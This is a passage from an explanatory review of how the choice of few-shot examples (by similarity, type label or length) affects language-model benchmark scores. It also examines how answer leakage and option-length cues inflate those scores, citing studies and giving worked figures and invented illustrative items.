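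The random baseline is suspiciously low, though. With random examples, Llama 3 8B scored only a few points above chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA (five options per question) and 25% on SWAG (four options). The best method scored over 60% on both tests, a far larger gain than in the other comparisons. Some of these differences probably come from the prompt or the scoring. Two of the six methods, "direct" and "channel", differ in how they present the examples to the model, and their CommonsenseQA scores were 8 to 14 points apart. The most useful comparison here is between the plain similarity method and the random baseline, because both come from the same software toolkit.

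The broadest recent comparison on tests with images, *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026), found that similar examples gave almost the same accuracy as random ones for nearly all models and tasks. It tested 26 models of up to nine billion parameters on nine tasks, such as counting objects and judging their positions. Each question had two to four options, and each prompt had four or eight examples.

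Each task had its own example pool, so even the random examples required the same skill as the test item. The experiment shows that closer matching within a task adds little accuracy, but it didn't test examples from a different task. The 250 test items per task are also too few to reliably detect a difference of a point or two on any one task. An effect as large as the one on HellaSwag would probably have appeared in at least one of the many models tested.

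Dogan and colleagues also found that examples of any kind barely helped instruction-tuned models, while some base models gained more than ten points from them. A model that does equally well without examples is unlikely to gain much from better-chosen ones. This could explain why the clearest gain from similarity was in GPT-J, a base model.

### What other tasks add

Similar examples have an advantage in text classification that they lack in multiple-choice tests. All the items in a classification task use the same set of labels, so the label of a similar text is a good first guess for the new one. In a multiple-choice test, knowing that an example's answer is B normally doesn't help predict the answer to the next question.

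Even so, similar examples often do no better than random ones in classification. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) had models classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. They scored the models by the F1 score averaged over the two classes.

| Model | Random | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
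| Llama 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Random examples beat similar ones for two models and tied for the third, though Elbouanani and colleagues write that random examples did better for all three. Class imbalance cannot explain the result, because every set had equal numbers of subjective and objective sentences. When GPT-4o-mini called a sentence subjective, it was right 69% of the time with random examples and 52% with similar ones.

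*Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 selection rules, most of them based on a single property of the examples. In the tests, five language models sorted news articles and user requests into categories. Many of the rules improved on random selection, but choosing by similarity alone or by diversity alone did worse. The most useful examples were hard to learn, meaning that a model in training keeps getting them wrong, and type matching is not based on this property.

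Similar examples do help in some cases, and how researchers measure similarity matters. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify software requirements. Six did best with examples chosen by weighted word overlap rather than by embeddings or at random. The smallest model did best with random examples. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), an early study of selection by embedding, tested GPT-3 on 100 questions with free-form answers. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest examples and 31% with the ten most distant. This comparison of extremes does not show how much similar examples improve on random ones.

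Any advantage from choosing similar examples should shrink as the number of examples grows, because each added example is less similar to the test item. If the prompt contained the whole pool, similarity-based and random selection would give the same examples. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested two Gemini models with up to 200 examples, mostly on tasks other than multiple choice. Where similar examples had an advantage, it stopped growing beyond a certain number of examples, and random selection nearly matched similarity-based selection on three of the four main datasets. On the fourth, which has 50 categories of question, random selection was still catching up at 200 examples.

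### How type matching can give away the answer

Matched examples can raise the score without making the model better at solving the questions, because the prompt may contain the answer or the choice of examples may provide a clue to it.

Near-duplicates are the more obvious problem. If the pool contains a reworded copy of the test item, a similarity search will almost certainly find it and put its solution in the prompt. Random selection of five examples from a pool of 1,000 questions would include that copy only 0.5% of the time.

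A few near-duplicates of test items in the example pool can produce a gain as large as those that studies report. Suppose 4% of the test items have a near-duplicate in the pool, and the model would normally answer 60% of these items correctly. If it gets all of them right by copying, the total score rises by 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points. Choosing examples at random from the same pool would raise the score by almost nothing.

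Near-duplicates can also lower the score. "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?" are almost identical in wording and can have the same four options, but copying the answer from one to the other gives a wrong result. An and colleagues suspect this kind of error on QuALITY. Even with a true duplicate, if the options are in a different order, copying the letter instead of the words gives a wrong answer.

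A similarity search can find a worked solution to the same question even after exact duplicates are removed. Lu and colleagues removed problems that had the same table, question and answer as another one, but the remaining 38,431 problems contain only 28,876 different question texts, so about a quarter of them repeat the wording of another problem. The tables usually differ, and the answers may too. Using such a solution as an example inflates the score if the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out the method itself, but not if it only measures whether the model can apply a method to new data.

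**Type labels that depend on the correct answer** are harder to notice. Consider this invented item:

```
A fair coin has landed heads ten times in a row.
What is the probability of heads on the next toss?
A. 1/2
B. 1/1024
C. It is impossible to say
D. Lower than the probability of tails
```

The correct option is A, so a benchmark designer might label the item "numerical answer". An evaluator who matches by this label will choose examples whose correct options are all numbers. The label never appears in the prompt, but a model that detects the pattern can rule out C and D. Its chance of guessing correctly then rises from 25% to 50%, even if it cannot solve probability problems.

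If a model answers 60% of such items correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score on them rises from 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70% to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. The score on the whole test rises by two percentage points if one item in five mixes numbers and statements in this way.

The label "asks for a probability" would not leak information about the correct answer as "numerical answer" does, because anyone can assign it from the question alone. The examples could then include some whose correct answer is "It is impossible to say". Labels for the kind of reasoning can also leak information about the answer if the designer takes them from the official solution. A similarity search can do the same if the text it uses for the test item includes the correct answer.

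Lu and colleagues' "same kind of answer" rule used labels of this sort. They divided free answers into whole numbers and decimals or fractions, and the answers to multiple-choice questions into table entries, yes/no answers and other text. For a yes/no question, the label adds almost no information, since the options already show what kind of answer to expect. For a free-answer question, a model can infer from examples with decimal answers that the result is probably not a whole number. This may not have affected the score much, because matching by school grade, which needs no knowledge of the answer, gave the same accuracy of 67.9%.

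## How can the length of an option give away the answer?

A distractor only has to be wrong, but the correct option has to be strictly true, and its author may need extra words to make it so. Here is an invented question:

```
What happens to a fixed amount of gas as its temperature rises?
A. It becomes heavier
B. It turns into a liquid
C. It expands, provided that the pressure stays the same
D. It loses energy
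```

Without its condition, option C would be false for gas in a sealed steel tank. The distractors are wrong either way, so the question writer has no reason to qualify them. Someone who knows no physics can still guess C because it is the longest and most carefully worded option.

Exam researchers have warned for decades that option length can point to the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, a study of medical questions with images, cite a 2002 review of item-writing guidelines by Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez for this warning. They list absolute wording as another clue. Unlike qualifications, words like "always" and "never" make a statement easier to reject, and they add little length.

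When a language model writes the distractors, the correct option can end up shorter than the others. This happened with *LvBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a test of five-option questions about films. The researchers first had ChatGPT write the distractors from two prompts. In one, they gave it the question and the correct answer and asked for wrong answers of about the same length. In the other, they gave it only the correct answer and asked for copies with one or two details changed. The distractors still tended to be longer than the correct option.

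A small video model, FrozenBiLM, scored 79.6% with distractors from the first prompt, 54.2% with those from the second, and 31.5% with distractors written by people. Guessing would score 20%. The model had probably trained on questions of the same kind, because 31.5% is also its score after fine-tuning in the main experiments. It could therefore have learned any feature that set the correct option apart, and length was only one of these. ChatGPT's distractors also resembled one another in sentence structure, and Zhang and colleagues describe them at one point as "either too short or too long". The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in scores came from length.

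In the finished LvBench, correct options average 17.5 words and distractors 17.4, but similar averages do not rule out a length cue. If the correct option were the longest in half of the questions and the shortest in the other half, the averages could be identical, yet always choosing the longest option would score 50%.

### How often is the longest option correct?

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is correct for 42% of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on average. Google's Gemma 2B, one of the two models studied, scored 44.0%, about two points more than always choosing the longest option without reading the question.

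Farrell and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge from models, so they needed questions that the model could really answer. They kept the 172 that Gemma 2B got right in all 24 orders of the options. When they deleted the question and showed only the options, the model still chose the correct one in every order for 39 of the 172. Length may have helped, but a model can also recognise that one option is a true statement about biology. Some clues even work against choosing the longest option, such as "All of the above", which is short but usually correct in WMDP-Bio.

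The amount that a length cue can add to a score depends on how much the model already knows. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Let *c* be the chance of guessing correctly at random and *p* the share of questions in which the longest option is correct. If the model switches from random guesses to the longest option, its score rises by

$$(1-k)(p-c)$$

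This assumes that the longest option is correct as often in the questions that the model has to guess as in the rest. With WMDP-Bio's figures, a model that can answer half of the questions without guessing would gain 8.5 points, and one that can answer 90% would gain 1.7.

Figures for other benchmarks are less exact. *Item writing flaws contaminated one of the most widely used AI datasets*, a blog post by the question-writing software developer QuestionWell, describes an analysis of MMLU-Pro by Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Always choosing the longest option beat random choice in every subject. The post gives no percentage, but describes the gain as similar to the gain from another flaw, a stray space before the correct answer. Choosing the option with the space doubled the number of correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry. MMLU-Pro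 has up to ten options per question, so a doubled score could still be as low as 20%.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested a simple rule on six video benchmarks. The rule uses only the wording of the question and options, without a language model or the video. It scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. The rule can use features of the text other than length, so these gains don't measure the effect of length alone. The largest gain was on EgoSchema, where the rule scored 29.7% and chance is 20%. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% on the same questions without the video, so a capable model can get much more out of the text than a simple rule.

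### Lengthening one option at a time

If correct options are often long, a model could use length to choose its answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change an option's length and keep the rest of the question the same.

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) lengthened options in questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They had GPT-4o write a longer version of every option without hinting at the answer. For example, in a question about the capital of France, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then used the longer version of either the correct option or one distractor, and left the other three options unchanged. The prompts contained five examples. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in per cent.

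| Model | One distractor longer | Original | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3 | 60.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 73.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6 | 85.4 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 65.5 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 | 78.8 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

Every model scored higher when the correct option was longer and lower when a distractor was longer. The changes were smaller on ARC-Challenge, where the models' baseline scores were higher. GPT-4o scored 96.5% at baseline, 97.1% with a longer correct option, and 95.5% with a longer distractor.

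Option length affected weaker models more, which fits the idea that length matters most when a model's confidence is low. But models with similar accuracy can still differ in how much length affects them. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o both started at about 85%, and a longer distractor lowered Qwen's accuracy by 9.8 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.9.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the rewritten option for Llama 3.1 8B:

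| Length of the rewritten option | Correct option rewritten | One distractor rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 words | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| 10 to 20 words | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Over 20 words | 84.0 | 61.6 |

The score rises as the correct option gets longer. The pattern is less clear for distractors. None of the three lengths lowered accuracy by more than five points from the original 65.5%, but accuracy fell by 12 points in the main experiment, where GPT-4o had no word limit. The wording of the rewrites probably matters as well as their length.

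Lengthening all three distractors did almost no harm, though it should have done the most if models simply preferred long options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8%, close to its original 65.5%, GPT-4o rose slightly to 85.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the correct option was now recognizable as the only short one. The models may therefore respond to an option whose length stands out, whether it is longer or shorter than the others.

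The rewriting could also have changed more than the length. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the longer versions, and may have made the correct option more convincing despite its instructions. The researchers checked 100 rewritten MMLU questions by hand and found a problem in one, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. But even if 5% of the rewrites had given the answer away completely, that would account for only about two of the 28.7 points Qwen2.5 1.5B gained and less than one of the 4.5 points GPT-4o gained, because the models already answered many of those questions correctly.

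Obvious hints therefore can't explain the result, unless they were concentrated in the questions that the models got wrong. A difference in style is harder to rule out, because only the lengthened option was in GPT-4o's wording, and a reader looking for hints or changes of meaning would have no reason to object to that. A version with all four options rewritten would have shown the effect of rewriting alone.

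### Four length conditions for questions about photographs

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, the October 2026 study of vision-language models, includes such a version. Its questions show a photograph of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish and ask which of four descriptions fits. GPT-4o wrote long and short descriptions, and the researchers combined them in four ways:

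- **Equal Long:** all four options are long.
- **Equal Short:** all four are about half as long, with two or three visible features each.
- **Shorter Correct:** the correct option is short and the distractors are long.
- **Longer Correct:** the correct option is long and the distractors are short.

The correct option keeps the same letter in all four conditions, so a preference for certain letters cannot explain the differences. Each question also comes in one version that names the species or model ("Yellow-headed Blackbird") and one that only describes it. The benchmark's total of 5,976 questions seems to count all eight versions of each question separately, which would make 747 different questions.

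The researchers tested three proprietary models on the birds and dogs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Model | Equal Long | Equal Short | Shorter Correct | Longer Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| | o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |
| Dogs, no names | GPT-4o | 86.1 | 75.6 | 55.8 | 97.8 |
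| | o4-mini | 86.1 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 96.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 57.5 | 86.9 |
| Birds, with names | GPT-4o | 89.5 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 95.8 |
| | o4-mini | 81.7 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 89.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Dogs, with names | GPT-4o | 85.3 | 85.3 | 78.1 | 94.7 |
| | o4-mini | 80.6 | 80.0 | 70.3 | 90.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 85.8 |

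All three models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much better when the correct option was the long one. On birds without names, GPT-4o scored 47.7 points higher in Longer Correct than in Shorter Correct. Including the names reduced the gap to 15.5 points, presumably because a model that recognises the species can ignore the description.

The gap was generally larger for smaller models with downloadable weights. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, scored 5.7% on dogs without names when the correct option was short and 99.2% when it was long. Larger models still showed the effect. On birds without names, the gap was 43 points for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 67 for 7B and 56 for 32B. The gaps were smallest on food, where Qwen2.5-VL 7B already scored 87% with equally long options, which again suggests that length matters less when a model knows the answer.

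The four conditions combine a long or short correct option with long or short distractors, so the two effects can be measured separately. For GPT-4o on birds without names, lengthening the correct option raised the score by 30 points when the distractors were short and 26 when they were long. Lengthening the distractors lowered it by 18 points when the correct option was short and 22 when it was long.

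The study measures gains and losses against Equal Long. On birds without names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% in Shorter Correct, 10.8 points below that baseline. It scored the same 54.5% in Equal Short, where the distractors were short as well, so the whole loss came from shortening the correct option, not from long distractors misleading the model.

### Is it the length or the detail?

A longer description of a bird usually mentions more of its features. A model with no bias toward length might therefore choose the long option because it matches the photograph in more ways.

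Suppose a long description mentions six features and a short one mentions two. Every feature in the correct option matches the photograph. The distractors describe similar birds, so half the features in each one also match. The table shows how many features match in each condition and GPT-4o's accuracy on birds without names.

| Condition | Matches, correct option | Matches, each distractor | Lead of correct option | GPT-4o accuracy |
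|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer Correct | 6 | 1 | +5 | 92.8 |
| Equal Long | 6 | 3 | +3 | 71.2 |
| Equal Short | 2 | 1 | +1 | 62.8 |
| Shorter Correct | 2 | 3 | −1 | 45.2 |

The scores of a model that only counted matches would put the conditions in the same order as GPT-4o's scores did. A preference for length alone would also explain the highest and lowest scores, but not why GPT-4o scored 8.3 points higher in Equal Long than in Equal Short.

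The researchers use the two equal-length conditions to argue that the rewriting itself had little effect. Accuracy in these conditions differed by about five points on average across models and subjects, far less than the largest gaps between Longer Correct and Shorter Correct. This makes it unlikely that long descriptions are much easier or harder for the models in general. The result does not rule out an advantage for an option with more detail than the others, because the options in both equal-length conditions are about equally detailed.

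They also inspected a sample of questions from every subject by hand. All the rewritten options kept the defining features, contained no false ones and still described only one class. Errors and ambiguous options are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the long options, by design, contain more information than the short ones.

A third argument is that GPT-4o, which wrote the options, behaved much like the other two proprietary models. This is evidence that GPT-4o had no special advantage with its own text. But if the longer descriptions are more informative, they would help every model.

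Another experiment started with bare class names as options and then added a description either to the distractors or to the correct option:

| Model and subject | Names only | Distractors described | Correct option described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, birds | 67.0 | 53.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, dogs | 75.8 | 60.2 | 93.3 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B, birds | 47.1 | 48.6 | 89.6 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B, dogs | 54.2 | 45.3 | 79.2 |

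The researchers attribute Qwen's 39.9-point gap on birds entirely to length, but the added words also describe the animal, which helps a model that does not know its name. InternVL's results on birds fit this second explanation better, since describing the correct option nearly doubled its score and describing the distractors did not lower it.

Blurred photographs provide better evidence for a preference that doesn't depend on detail, because the model can hardly check a description against a picture it can't make out. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy on birds without names. In the last row, the photographs are clear, but the model judges each option separately with "yes" or "no", and its answer is the option with the most probable "yes".

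| Test | Equal Long | Equal Short | Shorter Correct | Longer Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 64.9 | 61.0 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Blurred photographs | 35.7 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 83.7 |
| Options judged separately | 58.4 | 51.3 | 62.8 | 45.7 |

With blurred photographs and options of equal length, the model scored only about ten points above chance. When the photographs were blurred but the options differed in length, it chose the correct option 84% of the time if that option was the long one and 12% of the time if it was short. Some colours and shapes probably survived the blurring, but matching them to the options can hardly explain this gap. The model may prefer long options, or it may treat detailed ones as more plausible even when it can't check the details, and this experiment can't show which.

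When the model judged the options separately, the preference for long ones disappeared and even reversed, since a short description has fewer features that could fail to match. The advantage of a long option therefore seems to arise when the model compares it with shorter ones.

The researchers also looked at the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave to the options at each of its layers, the successive steps of its computation, on 200 bird questions with a short correct option. In the early layers, the model favoured neither the correct option nor the long distractors, but from about layer 14 onwards it preferred a long distractor on average. In the questions it got wrong, it typically began to prefer the long distractors at layer 19 with clear photographs and at layer 11 with blurred ones. This fits the idea that the model relies more on the text when the picture is poor, but the long distractors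 were also more detailed, so length alone may not explain the preference.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment has less of this problem, because the added words were meant to be irrelevant. For example, the fame of Parisian cuisine does not make Paris more likely to be the capital. The large gains of the smaller models are therefore better evidence that extra words can make a model more likely to choose an option without helping it to answer. But when all three distractors were longer, GPT-4o lost nothing on MMLU, while on birds without names it scored 18 points lower than with Equal Short. Part of the difference may be that the added detail was relevant only for the birds, but the tests also differ in other ways, including the photographs.

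An experiment would have to vary the two causes independently to separate their effects, for example by padding a description with words that add no features or by fitting more features into the same number of words.

Effects as large as those in the rewritten questions are unlikely in ordinary tests, where options seldom differ so much in length. Removing the length difference from 306 existing medical questions with a conspicuously long correct option lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Wang and colleagues caution that changes in wording and plausibility may have contributed to the drop.

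## Does matching examples by length help, and can it teach the model a length cue?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of length-matched and random examples on a multiple-choice test, so it is unclear whether length matching raises accuracy there. In the closest experiment, which used another task, examples as long as the test item gave slightly worse results than longer ones. The risks are better documented. Examples can teach a model to link a text's length with its label, and an evaluator who chooses examples whose correct option is as long as the test item's may reveal the answer.

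### Length-matched and longer examples on LAMBADA

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, where the model reads a passage and predicts its last word. They kept only test passages of 200 to 300 characters. For each one, they randomly drew five examples, either from 47 passages in the same length range or from 47 passages of 500 to 600 characters.

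| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Five short ones, as long as the test item | 69.8 |
| Five long ones | 70.7 |
| Five short ones, each included twice | 69.6 |
| Ten different short ones | 71.4 |

The long examples did 0.9 points better, although their length did not match. The longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain, because including each short example twice made the prompt about as long without raising accuracy.

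These differences are small, and Xie and colleagues give no margin of error for them. On a test of 1,000 items, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 0.9 points could be due to chance, even though every condition used the same items. A large benefit from length matching looks unlikely for this model and task, unless the extra text in the long examples offset it.

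Xie and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect long examples to help. In their theory, every document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography. A model that has learned many concepts uses the examples to work out which one applies. Each token of an example provides evidence, but the jump from one example to the next is unlike ordinary text and adds noise. As the number of examples grows, the model settles on the right concept *θ\** if the following holds for every other concept *θ*:

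$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

*L* is the number of tokens in each example, and KL*ⱼ* measures how well token *j* distinguishes the two concepts on average. The terms on the right are the errors from the start of each example and the break before it. Longer examples add evidence on the left without changing the right side. Even when the condition fails, the bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*L*. In simulations with small models trained on artificial text, accuracy rose as examples grew from three tokens to ten.

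This argument supports using long examples, but it doesn't show that matching their length to the test item helps. The theory assumes all the examples have the same length, and Xie and colleagues leave the effect of a mismatch with the test item to later work.

### A few long examples or many short ones?

Long examples take up space that could hold more short ones. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, studied this trade-off by limiting prompt length. They sorted the example pool into four length groups and filled each prompt with random examples from one group. The table shows F1 scores at a limit of 4,000 tokens on Beat the AI, a reading test whose questions were written to defeat earlier systems. F1 here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The number of examples is in brackets.

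| Model | 48–84 tokens | 195–231 tokens | 342–377 tokens | 452–487 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 67.9 (51) | 64.5 (18) | 63.3 (11) | 63.0 (4) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 59.5 (56) | 52.2 (15) | 48.3 (11) | 47.0 (7) |
| Phi-4 | 66.0 (51) | 57.5 (18) | 50.3 (10) | 48.2 (8) |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.0 (55) | 56.2 (15) | 55.6 (10) | 54.6 (7) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 (48) | 66.8 (15) | 65.2 (11) | 64.0 (7) |
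| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0 (41) | 58.2 (15) | 58.1 (10) | 56.8 (7) |

The shortest examples did best with all six models. They also beat random examples from the whole pool. But prompts with the shortest examples contained at least 41 examples, while prompts with the longest contained at most eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of number. Each score is also the highest that a group reached at any prompt size up to the limit, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

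The LAMBADA results are consistent with this. Five long examples did slightly better than five short ones, but ten short examples did better than five long ones while taking up about the same space.

Perez and colleagues did not match examples to individual test items. The Beat the AI pool ranged from 48 to 781 tokens, so the examples that worked best were probably shorter than most of the test items. On Natural Questions, where the examples include whole Wikipedia articles, the shortest group did best for three of four models, but by smaller margins. Its examples were 512 to 1,434 tokens long, and the best prompts often contained only a few of them.

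A third test, ANLI, provides weak evidence that matching helps. The model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. Examples of 100 to 118 tokens did best for three of the six models. This is one of the most common length ranges in the pool, so these examples were probably close in length to many test items. But the shortest group did best for two other models, and the remaining model did best with a single example from the longest group. For Gemma 3 27B, the best group was less than a point ahead of the longest.

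Total prompt length can have a much larger effect than any of these differences. In one experiment, *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) replaced random examples with ones retrieved from the training data, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5%. When the researchers reduced the number of retrieved examples until the prompt was as long as before, accuracy returned to about 68.1%, which suggests that the longer prompt caused the drop, not the retrieval method. A drop this large is probably not typical, because the experiment used cases where random examples already did worse than step-by-step reasoning.

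The same study used a reworded version of the test problem as an ideal example, then lengthened the prompt by repeating this example or adding unrelated ones. Scores were lower with the longer prompts. Repetition adds no new content, so length itself seems to have caused some of the drop. On LAMBADA, however, repeating the examples barely changed the score, perhaps because those prompts were still short.

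Choosing the longest examples gives mixed results. In *Verb-ICL* (2026), a pool of the longest examples did worse than a random pool on two tests in which the model turns text into structured output. On TabMWP, the examples with the wordiest questions did slightly better than random ones, though perhaps by chance.

### Length matching as a control

Researchers have also matched lengths to keep length from distorting a comparison. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the questions in the examples need to resemble those in the test. They replaced the example questions with sentences from news articles that were about as long as the test item, so a difference in length was unlikely to explain any drop in accuracy. They drew the ordinary examples at random, without matching length.

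Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four combinations of model and scoring method. The tests included the multiple-choice benchmarks OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, ARC and COPA (in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect). With one scoring method, GPT-J did worse on multiple-choice tests with the news sentences than with no examples.

Text of the right length is therefore a poor substitute for a real question from the same test. Min and colleagues didn't test whether length matching helps when the examples are real questions.

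### How examples teach a model to use length

If a prompt contains eight short texts labelled "True" and eight long ones labelled "False", a model could conclude that long texts are false and mislabel a long text that is true. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) tests whether this happens.

They used seven datasets with two classes each. In four, the model judges whether one text follows from another or answers a question. In two, it judges whether a pair of sentences mean the same thing, and in one, whether a film review is positive. The five models, GPT-Neo, OPT, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 examples, the eight longest of one class and the eight shortest of the other. The researchers also ran the test with the classes swapped, and with random examples for comparison. They averaged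 each result over four trials to reduce the influence of example order.

Schoch and Ji tested for length bias by sorting the test texts into six groups by length and measuring accuracy separately for each class. If a model has learned that "True" texts are short, then as texts get longer, its accuracy should fall on true texts and rise on false ones.

Schoch and Ji found that models did worse on texts whose length differed from that of the examples of the same class. They show the size of the effect only in charts, and it varied between models and datasets. The prompt alone can therefore create a kind of bias that researchers had mostly studied in training. Models fine-tuned on 200 examples chosen in the same way also learned to use length.

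Llama 3 and GPT-Neo generally began to show the bias at about eight examples, and it usually grew stronger up to 32, the largest number tested, even though the difference in length shrank. With two examples, the researchers could use the longest and shortest texts, but with 32 they also had to include less extreme ones. On RTE, one of the inference datasets, the average difference fell from 260 words to 180.

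The results showed no consistent trend with model size across versions of OPT from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Schoch and Ji expect their results to hold for larger models but did not test any.

**Size of the length difference.** The researchers then made the examples less extreme by drawing them at random from the longest and shortest quarter, half or three quarters of each class, instead of using the very longest and shortest texts. The table shows the average number of words in the 16 examples for two of the datasets, with short texts for "True" and long ones for "False". The figures include a few words of the prompt.

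| Where the examples came from | HANS, true | HANS, false | PAWS-X, true | PAWS-X, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme texts | 13.0 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 83.5 |
| Outer quarter | 16.9 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
| Outer half | 18.7 | 22.7 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Outer three quarters | 19.7 | 22.0 | 54.0 | 63.3 |

Llama 3 still showed the bias when the length differences were smallest, though less strongly. Schoch and Ji put the smallest difference on HANS at about three words, but their own figures are 2.3 words in the table and 1.6 with the classes swapped. A difference this small would be easy to overlook when checking a prompt by eye.

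**Undoing a bias from training.** Schoch and Ji also gave examples to models that had learned a length bias through fine-tuning. Sixteen random examples were enough to counteract it. Examples with the opposite link between length and class worked less well, because the models then learned the opposite bias. Schoch and Ji conclude that random selection may be enough if the dataset is balanced, but a dataset with a built-in cue may need a more careful method.

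### Does the same happen with the length of options?

Schoch and Ji varied the length of the input in classification, where the model only has to link long inputs with the same label throughout the prompt. In a multiple-choice test, the cue is the length of one option compared with the others, so the model would have to learn that the correct option is usually the longest, whichever letter it has. No published experiment seems to have tested whether five examples can teach this.

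Few-shot examples could plausibly teach a model to choose long options. In the test built from random words, models picked up a pattern in the position of the correct answers from five examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that many models tend to choose long options before they have seen any pattern, so examples with long correct options would only have to strengthen that tendency.

But models don't adopt every surface pattern they are shown. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models relied much more on sentiment than on shallow features such as punctuation. A model may likewise ignore the length of the examples' answers if their content is enough to predict which are correct. But the study also found that strong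 biases are hard to override, so an existing bias toward long options could be hard to remove with a few well-chosen examples.

Min and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the effect was small in older models. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with randomly chosen options, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by only 1.7 points on average. The replacement also removes most of any link between length and correctness, so such a link can hardly have added more than 1.7 points on average. However, their prompts showed only the chosen answer, so the models couldn't see whether it was the longest option.

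Even in prompts of this kind, the model can learn what sort of answer to expect. When Min and colleagues used random English words as answers instead, accuracy with the usual scoring method fell by another 5 to 16 points on both multiple-choice and classification tasks. They suggest that the options in a test have a recognisable style, such as names of objects, and that models use it. The typical length of an answer could be part of that style. A length cue would be harmless if all the options of the test item were about equally long, but not if only the correct option were similar in length to the example answers.

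### Matching on the length of the correct option

An evaluator can create exactly this situation by choosing examples whose correct options are as long as that of the test item. Here is an invented item:

```
Why does ice float on water?
A. Surface tension
B. It is less dense
C. The air above the water pulls the ice up
D. Ice is slippery, so the water cannot pull it down below the surface
```

The correct option, B, has four words. The others have two, nine and 13. The evaluator looks up the answer and selects five examples whose correct options have between three and five words:

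| Example | Correct option | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Why do leaves look green? | They reflect green light | 4 |
| What keeps the planets in orbit? | The gravity of the Sun | 5 |
| What do bees collect from flowers? | Nectar and pollen | 3 |
| What carries oxygen around the body? | Red blood cells | 3 |
| Why does a rubbed balloon stick to a wall? | It has static electricity | 4 |

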